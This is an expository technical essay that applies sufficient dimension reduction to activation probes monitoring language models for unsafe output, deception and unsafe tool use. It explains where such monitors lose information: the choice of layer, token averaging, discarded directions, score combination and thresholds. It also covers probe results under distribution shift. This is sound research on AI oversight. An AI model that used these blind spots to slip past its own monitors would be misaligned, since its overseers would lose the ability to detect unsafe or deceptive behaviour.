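# When low-dimensional monitors of model internals lose safety-relevant directions

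## What does a monitor of model internals read, and what does it discard?

A monitor of model internals is a small program that runs alongside a language model. While the model processes a text, the monitor takes very few of the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer and uses them to predict whether the model is about to behave unsafely, for instance by giving instructions for a weapon or deceiving its user. Sufficient dimension reduction, a branch of statistics, studies when a short summary of many measurements predicts an outcome as well as all the measurements do, so it offers a way to work out what such a monitor loses.

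### Activations

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which updates every token's vector, mixing in information from earlier tokens. An activation, written X, is the vector at one layer and one token position.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate the compute needed to run a probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Such a model produces about 188,000 numbers per token, or 188 million for a conversation of a thousand tokens. A monitor reduces these to a single yes or no.

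### From activation to alarm

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each of the d numbers in an activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b, or w'x + b for short.

A monitor is a probe, or several, with a threshold above which it raises an alarm.

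The weights come from examples that each have an unsafe label Y, which is 1 if the behaviour in question occurred and 0 if it did not. Logistic regression maps the score to a value between 0 and 1 and picks the w and b that bring this value as close as possible to the labels. Another method, which needs less computation, subtracts the average activation of the safe examples from that of the unsafe ones and uses the difference as w. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used both methods to train probes for deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and "high-stakes" conversations, in which a bad answer could do real damage. They trained these probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers.

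Ideally, the score tracks the unsafe probability p(x), the chance that Y is 1 when the activation is x. This probability can be far from both 0 and 1, because an activation may not determine the label. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe two exchanges that open with the same harmless passage, after which only one turns harmful. Because their labels apply to whole exchanges, the passage is labeled unsafe in one and safe in the other, even though its activations are identical in both. No monitor could distinguish the two exchanges at that point, because the activations do not yet contain the necessary information. This is a different problem from a monitor discarding information that the activations do contain.

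### Measuring a monitor

Researchers usually summarise a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random unsafe case above a random safe one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be calculated without choosing a threshold. A monitor in use needs a threshold for raising the alarm, so its false-positive rate, the share of safe cases that set off the alarm, matters too.

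A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many unsafe cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, reports a probe for outright falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs when its threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), the best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but on the test sets it found 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. If 1,000 of a million exchanges were unsafe, a monitor with those rates would raise 430 correct alarms and nearly 10,000 false ones.

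Scores also fall under distribution shift, when a monitor's inputs in use differ from those it was trained on. Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes probes reached AUROCs between 0.885 and 0.996 on held-out synthetic examples like those used in training, but their AUROCs were 0.20 to 0.28 lower on real conversations. Thresholds can also work poorly on different inputs. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged between 29% and 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

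### Why developers use probes anyway

The main reason to monitor a model's internals is that it takes little extra computation. The monitored model computes its activations whether or not anyone reads them, so a probe adds only its own multiplications. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe reading all 46 layers takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model reading the same text takes some 8 billion. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes performed comparably to medium-sized language models used as monitors, with around a millionth of the computation.

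Such savings have led companies to use probes in commercial products. Google DeepMind uses them in its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards for its Fable model also screen internal activations first and leave the final decision to a second classifier, according to SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public*. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the same two-stage design on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Hired testers attacked the system for roughly 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability, so a system whose first stage uses little compute can still be hard to break. However, an unsafe exchange that scores low on the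 probe never reaches the larger classifier, which therefore cannot compensate for what the probe discards.

A second reason is that activations sometimes distinguish cases that the model's output does not. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, collected pairs of agent transcripts with identical messages and an identical final action. The pairs differed only in the description of the tool the agent called, which made one transcript in each pair unsafe. The outputs of three guard models, separate models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, ranked the pairs no better than chance. A single direction in the guards' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. Reporting the best layer inflates that figure somewhat, but the gap from chance is far too wide for this to explain.

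### Where information goes missing

A monitor discards information in four successive steps between the full set of activations and the alarm: choosing a layer, choosing or averaging token positions, projecting to fewer dimensions, and computing the final score.

Most probes read one layer. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer was 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes conversations, so no single layer would have suited all three. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and missed about 1.4% of recorded attacks; probes on fewer layers did consistently worse. Later layers add no new information in the strict sense, because the activations of one layer, taken at all positions, fully determine those of the next. But layers differ in how easily a weighted sum can extract the information and in how much of it has gathered at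 any one position.

A text of a thousand tokens has a thousand activations at the chosen layer, which the designer must also reduce to one verdict. One option is to keep only the last token's activation. Since each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, this vector holds some trace of the whole text, but in compressed and filtered form, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out. Averaging over all tokens dilutes a signal that appears in only a few. Taking the maximum keeps a brief signal but makes the monitor sensitive to outliers, a trade-off that *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes.

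Whether averaging or reading only the last token loses more useful evidence depends on where the evidence is in the text. In high-stakes conversations, where it is spread throughout, Bajwa and Poesio's best averaging probe had an AUROC of 0.774 on real conversations, and their best last-token probe had 0.687. The last-token probe did better on sycophancy, because the replies followed a template and differed mainly in the last word. Averaging also dilutes short signals in long inputs. If 50 tokens in a prompt of 5,000 each score 10 points above the rest, the mean rises by only 0.1 points. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe on the plain average detected requests about biological weapons less well than the smallest separate classifier they tried. When they kept the same training but used the peak of a running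 average of token scores, the probe matched considerably larger classifiers.

The third loss comes from the projection, a linear map B that turns a long activation vector X into a shorter vector B'X. For a single linear probe, B is the weight vector w and B'X is one number. For example, a probe on three-coordinate activations might have weights (2, 1, 0) and constant −3. It gives the activation (1, 2, 0) a score of 2 + 2 + 0 − 3 = 1. It gives (2, 0, 5) the same score, 4 + 0 + 0 − 3 = 1, even though the two vectors are far apart, so the score can't be used to distinguish them.

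Their difference is (1, −2, 5), which the weights map to zero. We call such a direction discarded, because moving the activation along it leaves B'X unchanged. In the example, the discarded directions fill a plane containing all combinations of (0, 0, 1) and (1, −2, 0). The probe's weights clearly show that it ignores the third coordinate. The direction (1, −2, 0) is easier to overlook because the probe reads both of the coordinates involved, but raising the first by one and lowering the second by two leaves the probe's output unchanged. Checking which coordinates have nonzero weights is therefore not enough to find out what a probe misses. A linear probe on a 4,096-number activation keeps one direction and discards a space of 4,095 dimensions. Ten probes with independent weight vectors would still discard 4,086.

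Whether the example monitor discards safety-relevant information depends on what determines unsafe behaviour. If the chance of unsafe behaviour depends only on 2x₁ + x₂, the score keeps everything relevant, and statisticians would call the projection sufficient. If unsafe behaviour instead occurs when x₃ exceeds 4, then (1, 2, 0) is safe and (2, 0, 5) is unsafe, but they have the same score, so no threshold on it can separate them.

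A monitor that keeps more than one number loses information when it combines them into a final score. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, trained two small networks, one to estimate the chance that a request is harmful and the other the chance that the model will comply, and multiplied the two estimates. A request with a 0.9 chance of harm and a 0.2 chance of compliance scores 0.18, the same as a request with a 0.2 chance of harm and a 0.9 chance of compliance, although the first is probably a harmful request that the model will refuse and the second an innocent one that it will answer. The threshold then reduces the score to a yes or no.

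### Unsafe in what sense?

The tie at 0.18 is harmless if the monitor is used to predict harmful output, because neither case is likely to produce any. If it is used to detect harmful requests, the tie is a serious failure. The two uses share the same activations and arithmetic and differ only in the label Y, so whether a projection keeps enough information depends on the label.

Work on monitors uses at least three labels that are easily confused: harmful request, harmful output and deceptive intent. A harmful request is a property of the user's prompt, so a monitor can look for it before the model responds. Harmful output depends on both the request and what the model does with it. Deceptive intent may not show in the wording of an answer. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's test sets, the honest and deceptive cases contain the same question and answer, and only the background given to the model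 beforehand makes the answer a lie. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.992 on that set. It was trained on examples in which the model was instructed to be honest or deceptive, so its label recorded the instruction rather than an observed intention. On role-play scenarios in which the answers differed, no probe scored above 0.706.

Different labels can also depend on different directions. Han and colleagues found that the boundary between safe and harmful requests became nearly perpendicular to the boundary between refusal and compliance in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B. However, they drew both boundaries in a two-dimensional plot of the activations, where angles may differ from those in the full space. Jiao and Anderson provide firmer evidence because they compared directions in the full activation space. The directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were nearly perpendicular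 through most layers, with a cosine near zero. Estimates of the same direction from two separate halves of the data had a cosine of up to 0.81 in one model and 0.87 in another, so noise does not explain the result.

A linear probe whose weights point exactly along the harmful-content direction discards a perpendicular tool-use direction. The probe may still detect some unsafe tool use, because if the two kinds of harm tend to occur together, the coordinate it keeps carries some information about the one it discards. Discarding a direction may therefore be harmless, either because the direction is unrelated to the label or because the monitor already gets the same information from what it reads. This is presumably true of most of the 4,095 dimensions that a linear probe discards. A discarded direction matters if the unsafe probability changes along it while everything the monitor reads stays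 the same.

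## When does a projection keep all the information about unsafe behaviour?

A projection keeps all the information about the unsafe label if the unsafe probability p(x) never changes along the directions the projection discards. Statisticians call this sufficiency, a term from Ronald Fisher's 1922 paper on the foundations of statistics. Fisher wanted a statistic, meaning a number computed from data, to summarise "the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample", as Cook (2007) recounts in *Fisher Lecture*. Sufficient dimension reduction applies the same standard to predicting one variable from many others.

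### The definition

A projection B'X of an activation X is sufficient if the label Y is independent of X given B'X. Once the projection is known, the rest of the activation doesn't help predict the label. Equivalently, among activations with the same projection, the safe and unsafe ones have the same distribution (Adragni and Cook, 2009, *Sufficient dimension reduction and prediction in regression*). If a monitor's projection is sufficient, a second classifier, however complex, can do no better than guess which activations with the same projection are unsafe.

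The condition is simpler for a yes-or-no label, because the single number p(x) fixes the whole distribution of Y at the activation x. The projection is then sufficient exactly when some function g satisfies

p(x) = g(B'x)

for every activation x that can occur. In the earlier example, where (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 5) had the same score, no such g exists if one activation is safe and the other unsafe, because g would need two different values at the same input.

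When a label Y has more than two values, a projection can preserve its average and still lose information about unsafe behaviour. Suppose Y records the severity of harm from 0 to 10. One activation might always lead to a severity of 5, and another to 0 or 10 equally often. A projection that maps both to the same point preserves the average severity but hides that only the second can lead to harm of severity 10. Cook and Li (2002), in *Dimension Reduction for Conditional Mean in Regression*, distinguish projections that preserve the average outcome from those that preserve its whole distribution. For a yes-or-no label, the two kinds are the same, because the average of Y is p(x), which determines the whole distribution.

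Whether a projection is sufficient depends only on the subspace spanned by the probes' weight vectors. For example, replacing two probe scores with their sum and difference loses no information, because the original scores can be recovered from them. Adding a direction to a sufficient projection leaves it sufficient, and the full activation is always sufficient, so it is more useful to ask how few directions are enough. Sometimes every direction is needed, and whether there is a unique smallest sufficient subspace depends on further conditions.

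### What an insufficient projection costs

When a projection is not sufficient, it maps some activations with different unsafe probabilities to the same point. A fibre is the set of all activations with the same projection. The best prediction a monitor can make from B'x is q, the average of p over the fibre.

To find the cost in squared error, split the monitor's error into two parts: Y − q = (Y − p) + (p − q). Squaring this produces a cross term, but its average is zero, because Y − p averages to zero at each activation while p − q is constant there. With E for the average over all cases, this leaves

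E[(Y − q)²] = E[p(1 − p)] + E[(p − q)²].

The term E[p(1 − p)] remains even for a monitor that reads the whole activation and outputs p exactly, because the activation does not fully determine the label. The term E[(p − q)²] is the error added by the projection. It equals E[Var(p(X) | B'X)], the variance of the unsafe probability within a fibre, averaged over fibres. Tasche (2021) calls this term the grouping loss in *Calibrating sufficiently*, and it is zero exactly when the projection is sufficient.

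A similar result holds for log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the monitor gave to the true label. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that the extra log loss is I(Y; X | B'X), the conditional mutual information of Y and X given B'X. This is how much the full activation would reduce the remaining uncertainty about the label once the projection is known.

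Their example has two equally common kinds of case, one with a 0.9 probability of having the label 1 and the other with a 0.1 probability, and a score that is 0.5 for both. The squared error is 0.25, of which 0.09 is unavoidable and 0.16 is grouping loss. The extra log loss is about 0.53 bits, out of a total uncertainty of one bit. Yet the score is perfectly calibrated, because half of the cases that score 0.5 have the label 1. Checking a monitor's stated probabilities against observed frequencies would therefore reveal no fault. Recalibration, which adjusts scores after training, can't help because cases that had the same score before still have the same score afterwards.

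When a monitor reduces an activation in several steps, the losses from each step add up. The monitor by Han and colleagues estimates harm and compliance, then multiplies the two estimates. Its squared error above the unavoidable minimum is the sum of the loss from reducing the activation to two estimates, the loss from reducing the estimates to their product, and any miscalibration of the final score. The first two terms make up the grouping loss. If the two estimates together kept all the information in the activation about the label, all of the grouping loss would come from the multiplication.

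Both formulas average over all cases, so the loss can look small when unsafe behaviour is rare. Suppose one exchange in a thousand is unsafe, the full activation identifies it with certainty, and the projection discards all of that signal. The extra squared error is 0.001 × 0.999, or just under 0.001, although the monitor is useless. Dividing this error by the total variance of p(X) is more informative because it gives the share of the signal that the projection discards, which is 100% in this example.

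### Predictive alone, or predictive given the rest

Checking each direction separately and keeping those that predict the label does not reliably avoid these losses, because a direction that fails this check can still add information when combined with what the monitor already reads. The designer may also keep directions that predict the label on their own but add nothing to what the monitor already reads.

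A direction can be redundant even if it predicts unsafe behaviour. Suppose x₁ is 0 or 1 equally often, and the probability p of unsafe behaviour is 0.8 when x₁ is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0. Let x₂ be a noisy copy that matches x₁ 90% of the time. On its own, x₂ is a useful predictor, because 73% of cases are unsafe when it is 1 and 17% when it is 0. But a monitor that reads x₁ can discard x₂ without losing any information about unsafe behaviour, because p depends only on x₁.

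Now suppose that x₁ is the sum of a signal and a disturbance. The signal is 1 in unsafe cases and −1 in safe ones, and the disturbance is 1 or −1 at random. The other coordinate, x₂, contains only the disturbance. It might, for instance, reflect the language of the text, which shifts x₁ whether or not the text is harmful. On its own, x₂ doesn't help predict the label, since half the cases are unsafe whatever its value. But in half of all cases the signal and the disturbance cancel, so x₁ = 0 and x₁ alone can't determine the label. The two coordinates together always determine it, because x₁ − x₂ equals the signal. Discarding x₂ therefore raises the squared error by 0.125 and the log loss by half a bit.

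Some probing methods select features in a way that would miss x₂. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tests, among other designs, probes that read the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. With few positive examples, a designer has to narrow this list somehow. The method keeps the features whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, then trains a linear probe on those alone. A feature that contained only the disturbance would have the same average in both groups, so the method would drop it before training the probe. Experiments would have to show how often this happens with real safety labels.

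In 1924, Fisher objected to a similar practice among researchers studying how weather affects wheat yields, who plotted each weather variable against yield to decide which ones to include. Fisher thought they should choose the variables without looking at the yields. This rules out choosing a variable for its individual relation to the outcome, but it can also discard whatever predicts the outcome. A common way to reduce data without using labels is to keep the principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. Cook quotes David Cox's reply that there is "no logical reason" why the outcome should not depend on the least important component.

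Probe studies use this kind of reduction too. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) compresses 10,752 numbers to 128 principal components before training its probes, and at one layer these components retain 52.7% of the variance. That percentage does not measure how much predictive information survives, because a component can have high variance without being relevant to the label, as Boonstra, Kim and Young (2025) argue in *Subspace Ordering for Maximum Response Preservation in Sufficient Dimension Reduction*.

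### One threshold can need fewer directions

A monitor that raises an alarm at one fixed threshold does not need to know p exactly. It only needs to know whether p is above the threshold, and this may take fewer directions. Suppose that

p(x) = σ(x₁ · exp(x₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Since exp(x₂) is always positive, it changes the size of x₁ but not its sign. The unsafe probability is therefore above 0.5 exactly when x₁ is positive, and a monitor with its threshold at 0.5 can ignore x₂.

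If the alarm threshold is an unsafe probability of 0.9, x₁ alone isn't enough to decide whether to raise the alarm. The alarm should go off when x₁ · exp(x₂) exceeds about 2.2. When x₁ is 1, the unsafe probability is 0.73 if x₂ is 0 and 0.94 if x₂ is 1, so the right decision depends on x₂.

For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are each −1 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. The probability of unsafe behaviour is 0.94 at (1, 1), 0.59 at (1, −1), 0.41 at (−1, −1) and 0.06 at (−1, 1). The table compares the best monitor that uses only x₁ with the best one that uses both coordinates.

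| | x₁ only | x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the threshold at 0.5 | 76% | 76% |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Unsafe cases caught at a 3.1% false-positive rate | 10% | 47% |

The monitor with both coordinates reaches the 3.1% false-alarm rate by flagging only cases at (1, 1). The other monitor cannot distinguish (1, 1) from (1, −1), and flagging every case at both points would set off the alarm on 24% of safe cases. To lower this to 3.1%, it would have to flag only about 13% of the cases at those points, chosen at random.

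Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 does not show the difference, and developers rarely run monitors at that threshold. They usually fix a low false-positive rate, and the threshold on p that achieves it depends on how common unsafe cases are and need not be 0.5.

*The Maximum Separation Subspace in Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Categorical Response* (Zhang, Mai and Zou, 2020) gives a more extreme example. The label is always 1 when x₁ is positive and has a 60% chance of being 1 when x₁ is negative. Since 1 is the more likely label in both cases, a classifier that picks the more likely label needs no directions, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.8 on the probability of label 1 would need x₁.

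Tasche gives a theorem that a projection is sufficient if and only if it allows the same lowest average loss as the full activation at every threshold t between 0 and 1. A false alarm has loss t and a missed unsafe case has loss 1 − t, so the average loss is lowest when the monitor raises the alarm whenever p(x) is above t. At t = 0.01, for example, a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm. Matching the full activation at one threshold therefore supports using the projection at that threshold, but not at others.

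The same distinction affects how designers choose the number of directions. *Model-Agnostic and Uncertainty-Aware Dimensionality Reduction in Supervised Learning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a "predictiveness gap" as the increase in prediction error from using only some of the dimensions, and shows that the number of dimensions needed to close the gap depends on the measure of error. If the measure is the share of wrong labels, the gap closes once the projection preserves the more likely label at each activation, but with log loss it closes only when the projection preserves p itself. A team that adds directions until accuracy stops improving can therefore stop too early, as it would at x₁ in the example with four activations.

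### Why one number can be enough

A single number can keep all the information an activation X carries about whether behaviour is unsafe. The unsafe probability p(X) is such a number, which makes it a sufficient summary of X. If p(X) is 0.3, no further detail about the activation can make that probability higher or lower. Tasche points out that this holds however many dimensions X has. Every yes-or-no label therefore has a one-dimensional sufficient summary, so the fact that a probe reduces thousands of numbers to one does not by itself explain these losses.

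This summary is usually not linear. In the threshold example, the single number x₁ · exp(x₂) determines p, so it is sufficient. No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ determines p if the coordinates can take any values, so a linear projection must keep both. A single linear probe is sufficient only if one weighted sum of the activation's coordinates determines p.

A nonlinear probe avoids this restriction, but its designer still has to learn p from examples. Tasche notes that estimating p directly from many features usually takes a huge dataset. The common alternative is to train a score first and then calibrate it. This loses no information if the score ranks all cases in the same order as p. Tasche considers such a matching order much less plausible when p is based on all the available information than when it is based on the score alone.

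Comparing linear and nonlinear probes on the same inputs gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost by using a linear probe. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, which studies the role of a model's written reasoning, compares logistic regression with a small neural network. On a task with three classes, the network was about 7 percentage points more accurate across layers. On a yes-or-no task that the paper calls bypass detection, both reached about 80%, and the paper concludes that the signal there is mostly linear. The accuracy lost therefore depends on the label, as the theory would suggest. Both probes read only the 128 components that remained after dimensionality reduction, so these comparisons don't measure the effect of what the reduction discarded.

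A nonlinear probe can score higher than a linear one partly by memorising examples. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found this when it trained both kinds to identify words from a model's activations. A large network trained on few unsafe cases could also memorise them, so the gap between the two probes may overstate how much information the linear probe misses. The gap may also understate this loss if the network has too little data to learn p.

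### Sufficient for which activation?

Whether a projection is sufficient depends on the choice of X. For a probe that averages over token positions, X is the averaged vector. A sufficient projection of that vector keeps all the information about unsafe behaviour that remains after averaging, but it cannot restore what the averaging removed.

Where a monitor reads within a layer also matters. *Model Internal Sleuthing* compared the residual stream, the running vector that each layer updates, with the output of attention, the step that mixes in information from other tokens. Probes for words and their grammatical forms were less accurate on the attention output at nearly all depths. A projection that keeps all the attention output's information about unsafe behaviour could therefore still do worse than one that loses some of the residual stream's.

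The formula for squared error extends to this kind of loss. Let Z stand for all of a model's activations, at every layer and position, and let r be the unsafe probability given Z. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that the error that seemed unavoidable splits in turn:

E[p(1 − p)] = E[(p − r)²] + E[r(1 − r)].

The term E[(p − r)²] is the error added by reading only X, and no choice of projection can reduce it. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, if the two kinds of case differ only in the activation at an early token and the monitor reads only the activation at the last token, every last-token activation has an unsafe probability of 0.5. Any projection of that activation is therefore sufficient, even one that discards everything.

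## When is there a unique smallest subspace that suffices?

A designer who wants a monitor to read as few numbers as possible would look for the smallest sufficient subspace, but several can tie for smallest, and they may have no direction in common.

Cook describes two ways to define the smallest subspace, either as a sufficient subspace with the fewest dimensions or as the intersection of all sufficient subspaces. If that intersection is itself sufficient, statisticians call it the central subspace and its dimension the structural dimension. In that case, a monitor's projection is sufficient exactly when the subspace it reads contains the central subspace.

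If p(x) = σ(x₁ · exp(x₂)) and the coordinates can take any values, the central subspace is the whole plane and the structural dimension is 2. If p depends only on 2x₁ + x₂, the structural dimension is 1. If the label is independent of the activation, the central subspace contains only the origin and the structural dimension is 0.

The central subspace can shrink when the label becomes coarser. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery II* (Glaws, Constantine and Cook, 2018) gives an example in which an outcome is normally distributed around zero for every X, and only its spread depends on X. Suppose the outcome is a severity score, and a developer labels every score above zero as unsafe. Half the cases are then unsafe at every activation, so the label's structural dimension is 0. With a cut-off well above zero, unsafe cases would be more common where the spread is wider, so a monitor would need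 the directions that determine the spread.

### Two axes that each suffice

The intersection of sufficient subspaces is not always sufficient. Chiaromonte and Cook (1997), in *On Foundations of Regression Graphics*, show this with an example where X is uniform on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1 and the outcome is x₁² plus noise. To adapt the example to an unsafe label, let p(x) = x₁². On the circle, x₁² = 1 − x₂², so a monitor can compute p from either coordinate.

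Each axis is therefore a sufficient one-dimensional subspace. The axes intersect only at the origin, so a monitor restricted to their intersection would get no information. Its best prediction would always be 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.125 for a monitor that reads either axis.

Chiaromonte and Cook also give an example with a unique smallest sufficient subspace but no central subspace. On the sphere x₁² + x₂² + x₃² = 1, again with p(x) = x₁², the first axis is the only one-dimensional sufficient subspace. The plane of x₂ and x₃ is also sufficient, because p = 1 − x₂² − x₃², but it meets the first axis only at the origin. A monitor that reads only this plane discards the first axis without losing any information about p. So showing that p can be written in terms of a discarded coordinate does not prove that a monitor has lost information.

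### Why a convex support is enough

Both examples work because a circle and a sphere have no thickness. Chiaromonte and Cook prove that the central subspace exists, for any label, if X has a density and a convex support. X has a density if its probability is spread over regions with volume, not concentrated on points, curves or surfaces. Its support, the set of possible activations, is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The theorem generalises earlier results by Cook, one of which required the density to be positive everywhere.

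The reason is easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose x₁ alone and x₂ alone are both sufficient. Then p stays the same when only x₂ changes, because it depends only on x₁, and when only x₁ changes, because it also depends only on x₂. So p is equal at any two activations connected by a staircase of horizontal and vertical steps, provided that every corner of the staircase is a possible activation. If the possible activations form a convex region with some area, small enough steps connect any two interior points. Therefore p is the same everywhere, and the origin is sufficient.

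On the circle, a staircase starting at (0.6, 0.8) can reach only three other points. A vertical step leads to (0.6, −0.8), and horizontal steps from these two points lead to (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). All four points have p = 0.36, so the staircase never reaches a point with a different p.

If two sufficient subspaces share some directions, the same argument applies to each set of activations that agree on the shared coordinates. The staircase has to stay within that slice of the support. It can if the support is convex, because every flat slice of a convex set is convex. *Geometry-preserving and interpretable dimension reduction of compositional data* (Park, Park and Ahn, 2025) describes a weaker condition, introduced in *Successive direction extraction for estimating the central subspace in a multiple-index regression* (Yin, Li and Cook, 2008). This condition requires only that staircases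 connect the points in each slice, and even some supports made of separate pieces satisfy it.

### Do activations meet the conditions?

None of these works is about language models, so applying their theorems to activations requires inference. Strictly speaking, activations have no density, because a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length can receive only finitely many texts and so has only finitely many possible activations.

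For discrete variables, *Generating Graphoids from Generalised Conditional Probability* (2013) describes the steps of the staircase as rook moves, after the chess piece. The earlier threshold example had four possible activations, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), each with a different p. Rook moves connect these four points, so x₁ and x₂ cannot both be sufficient. But the sums 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ each take a different value at each point, so either sum identifies the activation and therefore p. Both sums are sufficient but point in different directions, so the central subspace does not exist.

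The same is true of any finite set of activations, because almost every weighted sum gives each of them a different value. So, strictly speaking, almost any single direction is sufficient, and the central subspace exists only if the label is independent of the activation. This doesn't help a designer, because a monitor using a randomly chosen direction would have to compute scores with enormous precision and learn a separate probability for every text. The central subspace becomes useful only if we replace the actual activations with a smooth distribution that resembles them. Statisticians often assume that the central subspace exists, as *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (2025) does, but for activations this assumption is about the smooth distribution.

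Many language models rescale each activation to a nearly constant length before a layer reads it. If a monitor reads the rescaled activations, its inputs lie near the surface of a sphere, where the central subspace can fail to exist even with smoothing.

This matters less in high dimensions than the three-dimensional example suggests. Suppose the smoothed activations cover a sphere in 4,096 dimensions, and two sufficient subspaces together span fewer than 4,096 dimensions. Projecting the sphere onto that span gives a solid ball, just as a hollow globe casts a filled shadow. The ball is convex and the projected activations have a density on it, so the theorem applies and the intersection of the two subspaces is sufficient. If a monitor that reads ten directions is sufficient, its intersection with another sufficient subspace can fail to be sufficient only if that other subspace has at least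 4,086 dimensions.

If the lengths vary slightly, the activations fill a thin shell, which has volume, so the weaker condition holds and the central subspace exists. But other subspaces can be almost as good. In the three-dimensional example with p(x) = x₁², suppose the lengths range from 0.99 to 1. The first axis is the central subspace, but 1 − x₂² − x₃² still matches p to within 0.02. A monitor that reads only x₂ and x₃ would add at most 0.0004 to the squared error, which would be hard to detect in any realistic dataset.

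### Copies of the same signal

An exact linear relation between coordinates also prevents a central subspace from existing. Park and colleagues study proportions, such as the shares of different bacteria in a sample, which always sum to one. Each proportion equals one minus the sum of the others, so dropping any one of them loses no information. Since this is true of every coordinate, no direction belongs to all the sufficient subspaces. Some language models subtract the mean of an activation's coordinates, which creates a similar relation by making the coordinates sum to zero.

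Exact copies of a signal are a simpler case. Suppose that x₁ = x₂ in all the training data and that p depends on their common value. Then a·x₁ + b·x₂ equals (a + b)·x₁, so any weights a and b suffice unless a + b = 0. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) gives a related general result. If a variable is a function of x₁ alone and also a function of x₂ alone, it is independent of x₁ given x₂ and of x₂ given x₁. A designer who tested the coordinates one at a time would conclude that each was unnecessary, although dropping both would lose the signal.

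One way to get a unique answer is to consider only the directions in which the activations vary. Here they vary only along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, which corresponds to equal weights. Logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights also gives equal weights, because the penalty is smaller for (0.5, 0.5), whose squares add up to 0.5, than for (1, 0), whose squares add up to 1.

Both are conventions, not evidence that equal weights are right. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give identical scores on every training example, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. If the copies later differed, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the three scores would be 1, 0 and 0.5. Only examples where the copies differ can show which one the label depends on, and distribution shift may produce such examples for the first time after training.

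Near-copies can cause the same problem. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) gives an example in which one variable lies either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and a second equals the first plus an error of at most 0.3. The outcome depends only on which cluster a case is in. For an unsafe label, p might be 0.9 in the positive cluster and 0.1 in the negative one. The error is too small to change a variable's sign, so either variable alone determines p. The two variables have a joint density, but no staircase crosses the gap between the clusters.

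A probe's training set could easily have this shape if its designers wrote only clearly safe and clearly unsafe examples. Peters proves that, for continuous densities, gaps are harmless if shared coordinate values link all the clusters. A third cluster, with x₁ positive and x₂ negative, would link the other two, and its unsafe probability would help show which variable matters. If one case in a thousand fell into that cluster, a dataset of 10,000 examples would contain only about ten that could distinguish the two variables.

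### Directions depend on the coordinate system

Even when the central subspace is unique, the weights that describe it depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose we rewrite each activation as z = a + Ax, where a is a fixed vector and A is an invertible matrix. Since x = A⁻¹(z − a), a score with weights w becomes

w'x = ((A')⁻¹w)'(z − a).

The new weights are (A')⁻¹w, and the vector a changes only the constant in the score. Chiaromonte and Cook show that multiplying the old central subspace by (A')⁻¹ likewise gives the new one, with the same structural dimension.

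Discarded directions transform differently from weights, because two activations that differ by v in the old coordinates differ by Av in the new ones. For example, if A multiplies the second coordinate by 10, the weights (1, 1) become (1, 0.1), and the discarded direction (1, −1) becomes (1, −10). The new weights still map this direction to zero, since 1 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.

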